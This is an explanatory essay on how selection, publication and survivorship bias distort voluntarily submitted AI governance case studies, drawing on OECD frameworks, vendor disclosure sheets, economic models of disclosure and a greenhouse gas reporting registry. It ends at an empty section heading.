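# Selection bias in voluntarily reported AI governance success stories

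## How self-submitted case studies become guidance

AI governance practices are the rules and routines by which an organisation controls its own use of artificial intelligence. One example is an impact assessment, which staff complete before a system goes live by answering questions about whom it will affect and what could go wrong. Some organisations have a review board that examines proposed uses of AI and may have the power to stop them. Others rely on human sign-off, where an official must approve a system's recommendation before anyone acts on it. Governments, international bodies and industry groups want to know which of these practices work, and much of what they know comes from organisations that volunteered to describe their own experience.

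In a self-submitted case study, an organisation describes the results of a practice it carried out and offers the account for publication. The organisation is usually an AI deployer, one that puts an AI system to use whether or not it built the system. An organisation whose review board caught a dangerous system is more likely to have something to report than one whose board met for a year and changed nothing. If the people who collect the case studies also prefer successes, advice drawn from the collection will make the practices look more effective than they are. Statisticians call this selection bias, which is error that arises because the cases one observes differ systematically from the cases one wants to know about.

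The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, publishes a great deal of guidance that draws on cases. Its *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) is a typical example, combining survey counts with boxes about particular governments. Of 36 member countries, 14 require a risk assessment before deployment, 12 have internal review committees and 11 audit systems after deployment. In the boxes, Canadian federal departments must complete and publish an impact assessment before they deploy an automated decision system, and Luxembourg has a committee drawn from several ministries. Australia tested a draft impact assessment in late 2024 with 21 agencies that volunteered, and a year later made the assessment compulsory for certain uses. Selection bias could enter even here. If the volunteers had more skilled staff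 than other agencies, the pilot made the assessment look easier than most agencies will find it. In *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, the OECD moves from description to advice, telling governments to strengthen "enablers" such as data and skills, set up "guardrails" such as risk management tools, and involve the public.

### One case on its way to the reader

The OECD's *Global call for 'Governing with Artificial Intelligence'*, open until 20 March 2026, invited governments worldwide to submit uses of AI in government, policy and governance initiatives, and tools that help officials use AI responsibly. Companies, universities and civil society groups could also submit if the public sector was closely involved or public servants were key users. The OECD meant the results to fill a public repository and inform governments' AI strategies.

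A hypothetical ministry uses AI to rank job applicants and has added a rule that a personnel officer must approve every recommendation. The call, its form and the survey figures are real.

The ministry adopts sign-off because it hopes officers will catch unfair recommendations. Other ministries try the same thing, but few governments record every attempt. Of the countries that the OECD surveyed, only Australia, Canada and Estonia require agencies to enter their AI uses in a central repository, and another ten keep one to which agencies may contribute voluntarily. In the rest, an attempt that ends quietly may leave no central record. Without a full record, we lack the total number of attempts, reported or not, which is the denominator needed to calculate a success rate.

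To find out some months later whether hiring has become fairer, the ministry would have to compare shortlists from before and after the rule, or from offices with and without it. Most governments have little practice at this. Only 10 of the 36 countries reported any study of the impact, financial or otherwise, of any AI use case. A ministry that does measure may get a null result, meaning that it detects no difference. For instance, women might make up the same share of the shortlist with sign-off as without it. Because officials can form a favourable impression without measuring anything, but can only get a null result by measuring, poor measurement biases the record towards success before anyone decides what to publish.

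Teams then decide whether to submit a case study. Some of the ministries that tried sign-off will have scrapped the whole hiring tool by now and moved its staff elsewhere. The submission form requires a name, an e-mail address and an organisation, which a team that no longer exists is unlikely to supply. This is survivorship bias, a form of selection bias that arises when failed projects or organisations are no longer there to be observed. Among the teams that still exist, those with good results have more reason to submit.

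The form does not explain all of this bias, since a ministry could use it to report a failure. The version of the OECD's *Global Call for AI in Government* (2026) for concrete use cases includes "discontinued" and "not initiated" among the possible project statuses. It requires an answer about challenges and lessons, and allows 1,000 characters for it, compared with 750 for results. The version for policy initiatives has the same boxes with the same limits.

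The problem lies more in what the results box combines and what it omits. There, the ministry reports its results so far, how it measured them, and the results it expects, so a project with no results yet can still fill it in with expected results alone. The form has no question about whether there was a comparison group or how many other offices tried the same thing. It does ask every submitter which conditions are "necessary for the success" of such an initiative, which one successful ministry cannot know. The ministry can report that its minister backed the project, but finding out whether a minister's backing is necessary would require checking whether any projects succeeded without it.

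Next, OECD staff review the submissions. They promised to feature the "top" use cases and governance initiatives in the Policy Navigator, the OECD's online database of AI policies, and said they might also profile cases in reports. This step can introduce publication bias, a form of selection bias in which favourable or striking results are more likely to be written up, accepted or featured. If one ministry reports that sign-off halved the number of complaints and another, equally careful, reports no change, the first is more likely to count as a top case. In the call, the OECD expressed particular interest in use cases "with measurable impact and potential for scale and replication". Asking for measurable impact is reasonable because readers learn little from a case without measured results, but officials are unlikely to read "impact" as inviting null results, which are just as informative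 when well measured.

The OECD's announcement gave no scoring criteria. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, was more open about a similar exercise. Its *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* reports 234 submissions from 32 countries, scored with set weights for criteria including clarity, justification and fit with the programme's aims. The number of submissions helps readers judge how strict the selection was, but it excludes ministries that never submitted. For its *Country Reports 2026* (2026), ICA, an international network of government IT officials, asks each country for both its most successful AI application and its most significant setback, which at least leaves room for failure.

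If a report uses the ministry's case, it will probably give it only a few lines. The 2026 OECD chapter has a box of such short examples from before the call. In it, a Korean procurement assistant cuts the time to prepare documents by 70%, an Icelandic chatbot handles 90% of citizens' correspondence, and a Brazilian system cuts audit processing from 400 days to 8. The box does not explain how these figures were obtained or what went wrong in the projects. The OECD is frank about such limits in general, and warned that the findings of an earlier report on 200 use cases, *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, were "not generalisable" to other government AI projects. But someone who cites a single example from a collection can easily leave out a warning that applies to all of it.

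The eventual reader of this guidance is an official in another country who wants to copy something that works. The OECD (2026) launched its AI Policy Toolkit for such readers in June, with an article that described the hardest part of AI policy as "finding concrete, comparable examples of how others made them work". The official picks a policy area, then a specific measure, and gets up to three examples from the same region of the world or up to ten from everywhere. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, which documents the design, the examples come from the Policy Navigator, which lists 2,297 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions. Three language models score each candidate document for relevance to the measure, and analysts review the doubtful ones. None of these checks covers whether the measure worked. The OECD states that it "does not vet submissions for effectiveness"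 and offers the examples as descriptions, without endorsement.

The first version of the OECD's Toolkit includes a questionnaire that governments use to look for gaps in their own policies. The questionnaire leaves out any policy priority for which the OECD's collection has no relevant example. The OECD publishes a list of these omissions and intends to fill them. Until it does, a measure that nobody has written up is missing from the questionnaire as well as from the examples.

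Other libraries work similarly. In July, Apolitical (2026), which runs a learning platform for public servants, launched a Government AI Navigator to which officials add their own projects. Apolitical promises that it will show what has worked, what has failed, and whom to contact "to replicate success".

### What a case can and cannot support

Whether this is a problem depends on what the reader takes from the case. The ministry's account could support a claim that the practice exists, that an organisation can carry it out, or that it causes better results. Selection weakens the support for each claim to a very different degree.

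One truthful case is enough to show that a practice exists. An official who wants to know whether any ministry requires sign-off on AI hiring recommendations does not need to know how many others tried it or why this one chose to report it. The OECD describes its Toolkit examples as accounts of what other countries have done, which implies only that the practices exist.

Claims about feasibility are nearly as safe. A ministry that has run sign-off for a year has shown that it can be done, and the next ministry may learn from its account how many officers it took and where the work piled up. Case studies are good at uncovering such details. *Using Case Studies to Enhance the Quality of Explanation and Implementation* (Widner, Woolcock and Ortega Nieto, 2022) describes a study of how Indonesia reduced open defecation after years of subsidising latrines that went unused. The researchers began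 with several guesses about why the government changed course, including new ministers and shifting budgets. Interviews pointed instead to a study tour to Bangladesh, where officials saw a different policy working "with their own eyes". National statistics would not have revealed this. Selection starts to matter only when readers infer from such an account that ministries like their own can usually do the same.

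Self-submitted cases fail to establish that a practice caused an improvement, for two separate reasons. One is that they don't show how many organizations tried the practice. Twelve ministries might report fewer complaints about hiring after introducing sign-off. If fifteen ministries tried it and the other three saw no improvement, the success rate is 80%. If 200 tried it and only those twelve improved, the rate is 6%. The published collection would contain the same twelve stories in either case.

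The other reason would remain even if every ministry reported. Suppose all 200 did, and complaints had fallen in 80 of them, or 40%. If complaints also fell in 80 of 200 similar ministries that never introduced sign-off, these figures would not be evidence that sign-off helped. Complaints may have fallen in both groups because there were fewer vacancies to complain about that year. If complaints had fallen in only 40 of the ministries without sign-off, or 20%, the gap of 20 percentage points would be some evidence of an effect, provided that the two groups were alike in other respects. Showing that sign-off reduced complaints requires this comparison, and a single ministry's before-and-after story provides only one side of it.

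Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues made such a comparison for human sign-off, in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an AI designed to be fair or a generic AI that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the work for the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination, and that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not remove it.

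The invented ministry could have had this same experience and still filled in the OECD's form truthfully. It could accurately report that an officer approves every recommendation, that the staff cope and that the procedure runs smoothly, even though hiring is no fairer than before.

One experiment does not settle the matter for every form of sign-off. A ministry that trained its officers to look for bias, or gave them more time per file, might do better. But there are other reasons for doubt. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A combination can fall short of that benchmark and still improve on the AI by itself. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which calls human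 review the most common safeguard proposed for high-stakes AI, makes a more basic objection. A general-purpose system that takes over an official's analysis saves time because the official doesn't have to repeat the work, but checking the analysis properly means repeating much of it. If that is right, readers should be suspicious of a case study that reports both large time savings and thorough human review.

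A good enough case study can, to some degree, support a causal claim without a comparison group. Widner and colleagues describe process tracing, in which researchers reconstruct who decided what, on what information, and test rival explanations against the record. That takes outsiders and interviews with several parties to the events. A 750-character box filled in by the organisation whose work is under discussion is a poor substitute for this process.

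None of this is unique to AI. *"Best Practices" Research* (2005) described public administration as having a "long-running love affair" with best practices and said that hardly anyone had examined the methods behind them. The OECD's Toolkit makes no causal claims, but an official who has to choose between a review board and human sign-off needs to know which one improves results, and will probably read the examples with that question in mind. Half of the countries in the OECD's survey said they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential efficiency or savings. Only 28% had measured the impact of even one use case, and the OECD itself questions what evidence the others are relying on.

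## What collections of AI governance cases contain and leave out

At their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began a process to agree on common standards for advanced AI. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework to monitor how organisations apply it. Organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI answer a standard set of questions about how they manage its risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Much like the OECD's 2026 call for cases, the framework relies on volunteers, and one of its aims is to identify and spread good practices. Outside researchers have studied who took part and what they disclosed.

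### Who volunteers

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, examined the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. Eighteen came from enterprises with 250 or more employees, three from medium-sized enterprises and three from firms with fewer than ten people. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework, fewer than half submitted a report.

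Earlier research provided little information about organisations that did not report. Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, and a team at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 organisations that had taken part. Bogen and colleagues point out that both studies covered only organisations that chose to report and completed the process. News coverage can obscure that limit. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) opened by saying that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. It did mention that reporting was voluntary, but 20 volunteered reports cannot support a statement about leading developers in general.

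Bogen and colleagues studied a wider group and sought out organisations that knew of the framework but had not reported. They collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework, worked in civil society or managed AI at large companies. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Small firms often lacked the staff or policy knowledge to complete a report, and some specialised companies assumed that reporting was meant for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build.

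How much bias to expect depends on why companies don't contribute cases. If a small company stays out because nobody has time for the form, its absence is unrelated to how well its review board works and doesn't make review boards look better than they are. Missing cases inflate the apparent success of a practice only if companies with poor results are more likely to be missing. Bogen and colleagues mention that companies may resist more comparable reports if the comparison would expose gaps in their practices, which could have this effect.

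The survey cannot show which kind of reason is more common, because it also relied on volunteers. They were recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. The survey adds explanations for the missing reports, but no information about how well the missing organisations govern their AI.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in May 2026, with a simpler form meant to attract smaller organisations. At the end of November, the OECD's public list had 60 reports from about 44 organisations. Of the reports, 25 date from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The newcomers include several small French firms and RATP, the Paris transport operator. The OECD invites all participants to update each year, but nine organisations from the first round had no 2026 report, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer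 AI21.

Version 2.0 also has a partial denominator, because at its launch the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report with the new form. Six months later, about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list. Mistral AI, Capgemini and Amazon were among those that did not. Some may still report, since the OECD accepts submissions at any time, and a missed pledge is not evidence of bad governance. But according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, its next analysis will use reports that arrived by 1 September. Unless the analysts also follow up with organisations that pledged but did not report, the analysis will again cover only those that submitted reports.

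### What the questions ask for

The original form had 39 questions, many in the form "Does your organization do X?" Answers ran from 9 to 60 pages, and Bogen and colleagues found most of them high-level and hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate practices they already used from ones they were planning or piloting. They described red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or other figures that would show whether their precautions worked. Bogen and colleagues don't attribute all of this to evasion. The OECD had designed the framework to compare approaches, and the questions invited general descriptions.

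The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaced this with 31 numbered questions, most of them built around tick-boxes. None asks for a measure that failed, a measure that the organisation abandoned, or the measured effect of any practice. Several come close:

- Question 2.B asks how the organisation uses incident reports to update its risk assessments and trigger corrective action. A respondent can answer fully by describing the procedure, without mentioning a single incident.
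- Question 13 has a box for organisations that analyse the root causes of problems and apply the lessons. It has no space set aside for the lessons.
- Question 15.A asks whether the organisation's public documents summarise the results of safety evaluations and red teaming, and requests links. This is the most direct route to actual results, though the results themselves stay on other websites.
- Question 23.A asks how the organisation keeps records of incidents and uses them for follow-up, but not what the records contain.
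- Question 27.D, on labels and hidden markers for AI-generated content, lets respondents mention whether they have tested them against removal. It does not ask how the markers held up.

A recurring "metrics used" field is for the names of metrics, not their values. One optional item covers the staff time and annual expense of compliance activities, so a reader might learn how much time and money the precautions took but not what they achieved.

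The new form improves on the old one in some ways. Tick-boxes make reports easier to compare, and Bogen and colleagues had recommended more structured questions. Organisations can say if a mechanism for telling people that they are dealing with an AI is only planned or in testing, and the question about controls on AI agents includes a box for "not currently implemented". But the new form is worse at capturing failures than the form for the OECD's 2026 call for cases, where a ministry could at least report a discontinued project.

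The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies that grew out of American state and local governments, directly asks companies that sell AI to governments about their systems' results. Its FactSheet has 23 open questions, including how the company measures performance and what level its system currently reaches. The coalition publishes many of the completed sheets. Filling one in is nominally voluntary, but in practice vendors must do so to join the coalition.

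In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two of the researchers scored each sheet from one to three on how much it disclosed. Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results, although the form asked for them. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number. Twenty-two sheets received the lowest score for training data. Vendors disclosed more about what their products were for, and 16 sheets received the top score in that category.

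When vendors did supply numbers, they were often impossible to interpret. One sheet listed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. In response to the question about performance, another listed a 70 to 90% cut in the time needed to write reports. That figure is useful to a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the faster reports were correct.

The interviews suggest that another prompt would not have changed much. Some vendors treated the sheet as advertising, some feared that competitors would read it, and others lacked the information because they had built on another company's model. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore advise governments to use the sheets to start a conversation, not as a basis for rigorous technical evaluation. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review. An agency could then ask what the reviewers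 do and how often they change anything.

The study covers one American coalition, was conducted in partnership with the coalition's leadership, and presents the extension to other disclosure schemes as a hypothesis. A FactSheet also describes a product on sale, so it is decent evidence of what a vendor is willing to put in writing but contains almost nothing about how an agency's own rules worked after the purchase.

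### What anyone checks

Collectors do not necessarily verify the cases they publish. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The notice on the current list states that the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them. The GovAI Coalition also reviews FactSheets mainly for completeness.

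The Hiroshima framework somewhat discourages lying by requiring organisations to attest that their information is accurate. Its pilot rules also allowed the OECD to remove an organisation from its listing if the information proved false. But an organisation breaks no rule if it describes its review board truthfully and doesn't mention the year the board missed a serious problem. Checking for false statements would not reveal the omission unless the form had asked about such failures.

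A study published in 2023 examined the OECD's database of national AI policies and counted 814 initiatives that 61 countries and the European Union had reported by August 2022. Removing duplicates and blank entries left 780. Governments claimed to have evaluated 48 of these, but the researcher followed the links and could find only four evaluations.

The researcher could not confirm the other 44 claims. Twenty-seven had no link to an evaluation, and eight led to a report that described a programme without assessing whether it had met its objectives. Three links produced error pages, two led to government websites that did not contain the evaluation, and one led to a document in Japanese that the researcher could not translate effectively. The remaining three had a document labelled as an evaluation but with no methodology, which the researcher counted as unfinished. Going by the governments'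 own entries, about 6% of programmes had been evaluated, but an outsider could confirm this for only about 0.5%.

Some of the missing evaluations may have existed offline or elsewhere on the web, so the 0.5% figure counts only those the researcher could find. Commenting on an early draft, the OECD said that governments had launched most of the initiatives in 2019 and 2020, that it might be too soon to evaluate them, and that it encourages countries to do so. That was a reasonable defence for programmes two years old, though the study noted that some had begun decades earlier. It would be a poor defence now that the programmes from 2019 are seven years old. Repeating the count would show whether they have since been evaluated. The old figure should not be used as a current estimate, because the database has nearly tripled in size since then. The study does establish that, while a government's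 entry in such a database is good evidence that a programme exists, it is weak evidence that anyone has evaluated it.

### Samples that depend less on volunteers

Collectors can also look for cases themselves. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on 200 uses of AI across 11 functions of government, from tax administration to courts. OECD staff found them through desk research, discussions with officials in OECD working groups, and the OECD's continuing collections of government innovations and AI policies. This collection could include projects whose teams would never have filled in a form, but a project still needed a public trace or an official who thought it worth mentioning.

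The OECD cautions against generalising from the 200 cases because of how they were collected. Many cases came from public services, civic participation and justice, but few came from policy evaluation. The OECD acknowledges that this may simply be because governments submit more information about some functions than others. Officials also told it that older systems can become so ordinary that nobody thinks to report them as AI. This could particularly affect tax offices, which have long used automated systems.

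To test the pattern, the OECD compared its cases with a European Union database of nearly 1,500 uses and a Latin American one of about 700. The rankings of government functions were broadly similar. This similarity gives some reassurance about where governments use AI, although all three collections could overrepresent visible projects. The comparison did not test whether the projects worked.

The OECD's statistics on benefits mostly count what governments intended AI to do. The OECD reports that 31% of the cases aim to improve productivity in analytical tasks and that 25% focus on detecting improper transactions and integrity risks. These figures don't show how many of the systems saved time or caught fraud. An official can use the collection to see what other governments are trying, but would need another source for a success rate.

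The AI Company Data Initiative comes closest to a sample with a known denominator. Its first report, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), covers 2,972 companies that the organisers selected whether or not the companies agreed to take part. The organisers set a quota for each industry based on how exposed its workers were to AI, then favoured companies with high market values and many employees. They aimed for about 60% of companies from developed markets and 40% from emerging markets, and added some that investors had nominated.

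Most of the data come from public documents such as annual reports and company policies. A language model read them and filled in the initiative's questionnaire, with instructions to record only what a document stated explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample to see whether the model had read the documents correctly, but these checks could not establish that the documents were true. The initiative also invited companies to correct and extend their entries. The report thanks 14 companies, fewer than one in 200 of those in the sample, for actively sharing their practices.

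The report's case studies cover ten companies and carry a warning that the information is not "a comprehensive or independently verified assessment". They make good AI governance look more common than it does in the full sample. Six of the companies describe how they train staff for AI, and the software company SAP says its employees keep the final judgement when they use its internal AI tools. In the full sample, only 31% of companies report any AI training or reskilling, and 12% report structured training across the organisation. Only 12.4% report a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems, and 2.7% report a formal registry of their AI models. The main benefit of the wider sample is that it includes companies with little AI governance to report.

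The wider sample has its own error, often in the opposite direction, because a company that carries out impact assessments but never discloses them looks the same as one that has never done any. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO note that a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction", and report that 72% of companies do not disclose any AI impact assessment. In an article about the findings, Thomson Reuters wrote that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", which the data cannot show. If the public statements are accurate, at least 28% of the companies carry out some assessment, and the true share could be much higher.

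The organisers favoured large companies within each industry, so these figures describe large companies better than typical ones. Among companies worth at least $50 billion, 16.4% report independent resources for AI ethics, compared with 6% of the smallest. A sample of ordinary firms would probably show fewer published practices. The organisers also dropped a few companies because they could not find enough information to fill in the questionnaire. This removed some of the companies that disclose the least, but it can only have changed the percentages slightly, because the final sample fell just 28 short of the target of 3,000.

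None of the headline percentages measures whether a practice worked, but the report does give a rough indication of how rarely companies volunteer bad news. The initiative used two language models to score the tone of more than 15,000 open-text answers about AI. About 7% scored as positive, 92% as neutral and 0.5% as negative. The Foundation and UNESCO read the neutral majority as a sign of caution from companies that are still building their controls. Tone is an imperfect guide, since a company can describe a failed review board in neutral prose. But if frank accounts of failure were at all common in what companies publish about AI, more than one answer in 200 would probably sound negative.

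## Why organisations report successes and withhold failures

A well-known economic argument, called unravelling, implies that accounts of failure should be far more common than they are. It holds that staying silent becomes risky for one group after another until almost everyone has disclosed. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with boxes that can each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may print a true statement on the label or leave it blank. A buyer who sees a blank label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have printed "at least three" and charged more.

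The same reasoning applies to ministries. Suppose 100 of them have measured how well human sign-off works, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If none publishes, a reader who knows only the spread will assume a score of 50 for each. Every ministry above 50 then gains by publishing. Once those have published, the silent ones average 25, so ministries between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too. The average among the silent ministries then falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, until only a ministry that scored 0 has nothing to gain.

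Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who may withhold facts but not misstate them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. If officials read collections of AI case studies with the same scepticism, selection would do little harm, because few ministries would stay silent and readers would assume that those that did had poor results.

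Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few of the salesman's facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest fact reported. A ministry that has 750 characters to describe its results is in much the same position. Even if all its readers were perfectly sceptical, it would report its best results and leave the readers to discount them.

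### Costs and missing evidence

Full unravelling happens only if publishing costs nothing and readers can check what an organisation publishes, know it has results to publish, and assume the worst when it publishes nothing. AI governance meets none of these conditions, and the failure of even one is enough to keep some bad results hidden.

Robert Verrecchia worked out in 1983 how the cost of publishing affects disclosure. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Smith, gives a simplified version in which an organisation publishes only if its score, minus the cost of publishing, is at least the score readers assume for silent organisations. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and organisations below a threshold T stay silent, their scores average T/2. An organisation at the threshold is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so T −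 c = T/2, where c is the cost, and T = 2c. If publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points, organisations scoring below 20 stay silent. If it costs 25, half of them stay silent, and the published scores average 75 although the true average is 50. At a cost of 50 or more, nobody publishes.

In this model, every organisation faces the same cost of reporting, but only those with weaker results are deterred. A shortage of staff time can therefore bias the reports too. A small firm with no time for the OECD's form might find the time if its review board had just stopped a dangerous system. Its absence is unrelated to its results only if it would not have reported whatever they were.

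Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would not affect their firm's future earnings. Dye argued that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without giving it away.

Suppose there are 200 ministries and only half have measured their results. The 100 without evidence have to stay silent, and their true scores average 50. If the others with scores below T also stay silent, readers will value silence at the average of the combined group:

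(100 × 50 + T × T/2) / (100 + T)

A ministry at the threshold score T does equally well by publishing or keeping quiet, so the average score that readers assume for silent ministries must equal T. Solving for T gives 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41. A ministry that scored 30 does better by keeping quiet, because readers will assume it scored about 41. The roughly 59 ministries that publish have an average score of about 71.

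The threshold depends on how many ministries have evidence. If u is the share without any, the threshold is 100 × √u / (1 + √u). When 90% have evidence, only those with results below 24 withhold them. When only 28% have it, which is the share of surveyed OECD countries that had measured any AI use case, the threshold rises to about 46. More measurement would therefore add results to the record and also make silence look worse.

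Some organisations may prefer not to find out whether their AI systems are failing. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) cites earlier theoretical work in which sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. A ministry that never compares its shortlists can truthfully say that it has no evidence of a problem. Outsiders cannot tell whether it chose not to check or lacked the money or skills to do so.

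In Dye's model, readers' estimates for ministries that published nothing are correct on average. Readers are mistaken only if they treat the published average of 71 as typical or overestimate the ministries that published nothing.

### Readers who trust silence too much

Jin, Luca and Martin tested how people interpret silence in a laboratory experiment with 324 participants, most of them undergraduates. Each played 45 rounds, paired with a different person at random. In every round, a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to one member of the pair, the sender. The sender could report the number or send nothing, but could not lie. The other member, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, so senders wanted receivers to overestimate.

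If unravelling worked, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender reported nothing. The experimenters ran three versions, which differed in whether players kept the same role throughout and whether they learned the true number after each round.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
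| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number behind a silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after a silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Without feedback, a sender who drew a 2 did better by hiding it, because receivers guessed more than 2 on average when the sender stayed silent. Senders understood this. When asked afterwards what receivers had guessed after a silence, those in fixed roles said 2.27 on average, which was almost exactly right. Receivers underestimated how often senders reported a 2 or a 3, so they overestimated the chance that a silence hid a middling number. This difference in accuracy held on average even when everyone had played both roles.

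Higher stakes did not significantly reduce the mistake. In an extra round that paid ten times as much, receivers lost about 9% of what the best guess would have earned, compared with about 10% before. Feedback after every round worked much better. By the last 15 rounds, receivers who got it guessed 1.50 after a silence, when the true average was 1.46. But receivers had to see their own mistakes. Their guesses did not improve when the experimenters showed players how often everyone had reported or hidden each number.

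That last result gives little reason to hope that a warning at the front of a collection would solve the problem. The totals gave receivers all they needed to work out the average hidden number, which no general caution about selected cases could do. Officials who read about AI governance also get hardly any feedback. They never learn what happened at the ministries that sent nothing, and they may wait years to find out whether a practice they copied worked at their own.

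The players were mostly students, earning about $27 each, and an experienced official might be more suspicious. But there is evidence of similar behaviour outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that film studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics before release, and that audiences did not fully realise these films were likely to be worse. Many restaurants didn't post their hygiene grades until they had to, and many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well.

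### Reported reductions and actual emissions

To measure how selective voluntary reports are, a researcher needs a second record that the organisations did not choose to provide. American electric utilities supplied both kinds of record. Under a 1992 law, the US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry of greenhouse gas emissions and reductions. Its web page, *Voluntary Reporting of Greenhouse Gases Program*, invited organisations to create a public record of their "achievements" and mentioned possible "special recognition". According to the Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006), 417 organisations had reported by the 2004 reporting year. The rules were kept flexible to attract participants, who could choose which gases to include and could report a single project instead of their total emissions.

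Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions that utilities reported with their actual emissions. According to Grist, an environmental news site, they checked eight years of registry reports against the detailed fuel-use data that utilities had to file with a federal regulator. Burning a known amount of coal or gas releases a roughly predictable amount of carbon dioxide, so the fuel records let them estimate emissions without relying on what a utility chose to publicise. Of 550 reports, 323 came from utilities whose emissions had risen.

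As a group, participating utilities reported reductions while their total emissions increased. Utilities that did not take part reduced their emissions. An official who used the registry to find utilities worth copying would therefore have looked only at the group whose emissions were rising.

Companies could report selectively without lying. Suppose a utility upgrades an old boiler and saves 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, then opens a new plant that emits a million. It can report the boiler and leave out the plant, even though its total emissions have risen by 800,000 tonnes. Grist also noted that companies could measure their reductions against a hypothetical baseline of what they would otherwise have emitted. NRDC, an environmental campaign group, recorded that 100 power companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects by 1999, while the industry's carbon dioxide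 emissions had grown by 20.3% since 1990.

The study does not show that the reported projects failed or that joining the registry made utilities dirtier. Participants tended to be large firms under strong regulatory pressure, and a utility's emissions can rise because it sells more electricity. Kim and Lyon therefore also looked at carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of output, and found that participation had no significant effect on it. Pressure from environmental groups made firms less likely to take part, which Kim and Lyon took as a sign that the groups saw the registry as greenwash.

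The utilities had another reason to report reductions, which might one day be worth money. In 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the department to make the registry a basis for awarding credits under a possible future emissions-trading system. Stricter rules followed in 2006, including certification and independent verification. The department has since proposed to rescind those rules, according to *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (Lewis, 2025), a submission from a free-market campaign group that favoured the change.

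Research found similar gaps in a later scheme, in which large companies answer a climate questionnaire from the organisation CDP. Stanny (2013), in *Voluntary disclosures of emissions by US firms*, found that many companies answered the questionnaire but did not disclose how much they emitted or how they had calculated it. The AI vendors who named a performance measure on their FactSheets but left out the number did much the same. *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* (2022) reports that total emissions rose at firms that had carbon management practices but no outside audit of their disclosures. This is a reason to doubt that a published AI policy is evidence of better results.

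The registry also shows that selection happens inside organisations. A ministry with ten AI projects can submit the one that went well, and readers will count the ministry as a success. A collection that included every ministry could still be badly biased if each chose which project to submit. Kim and Lyon could detect the problem because the law required utilities to file fuel data anyway.

### What an AI deployer risks by admitting failure

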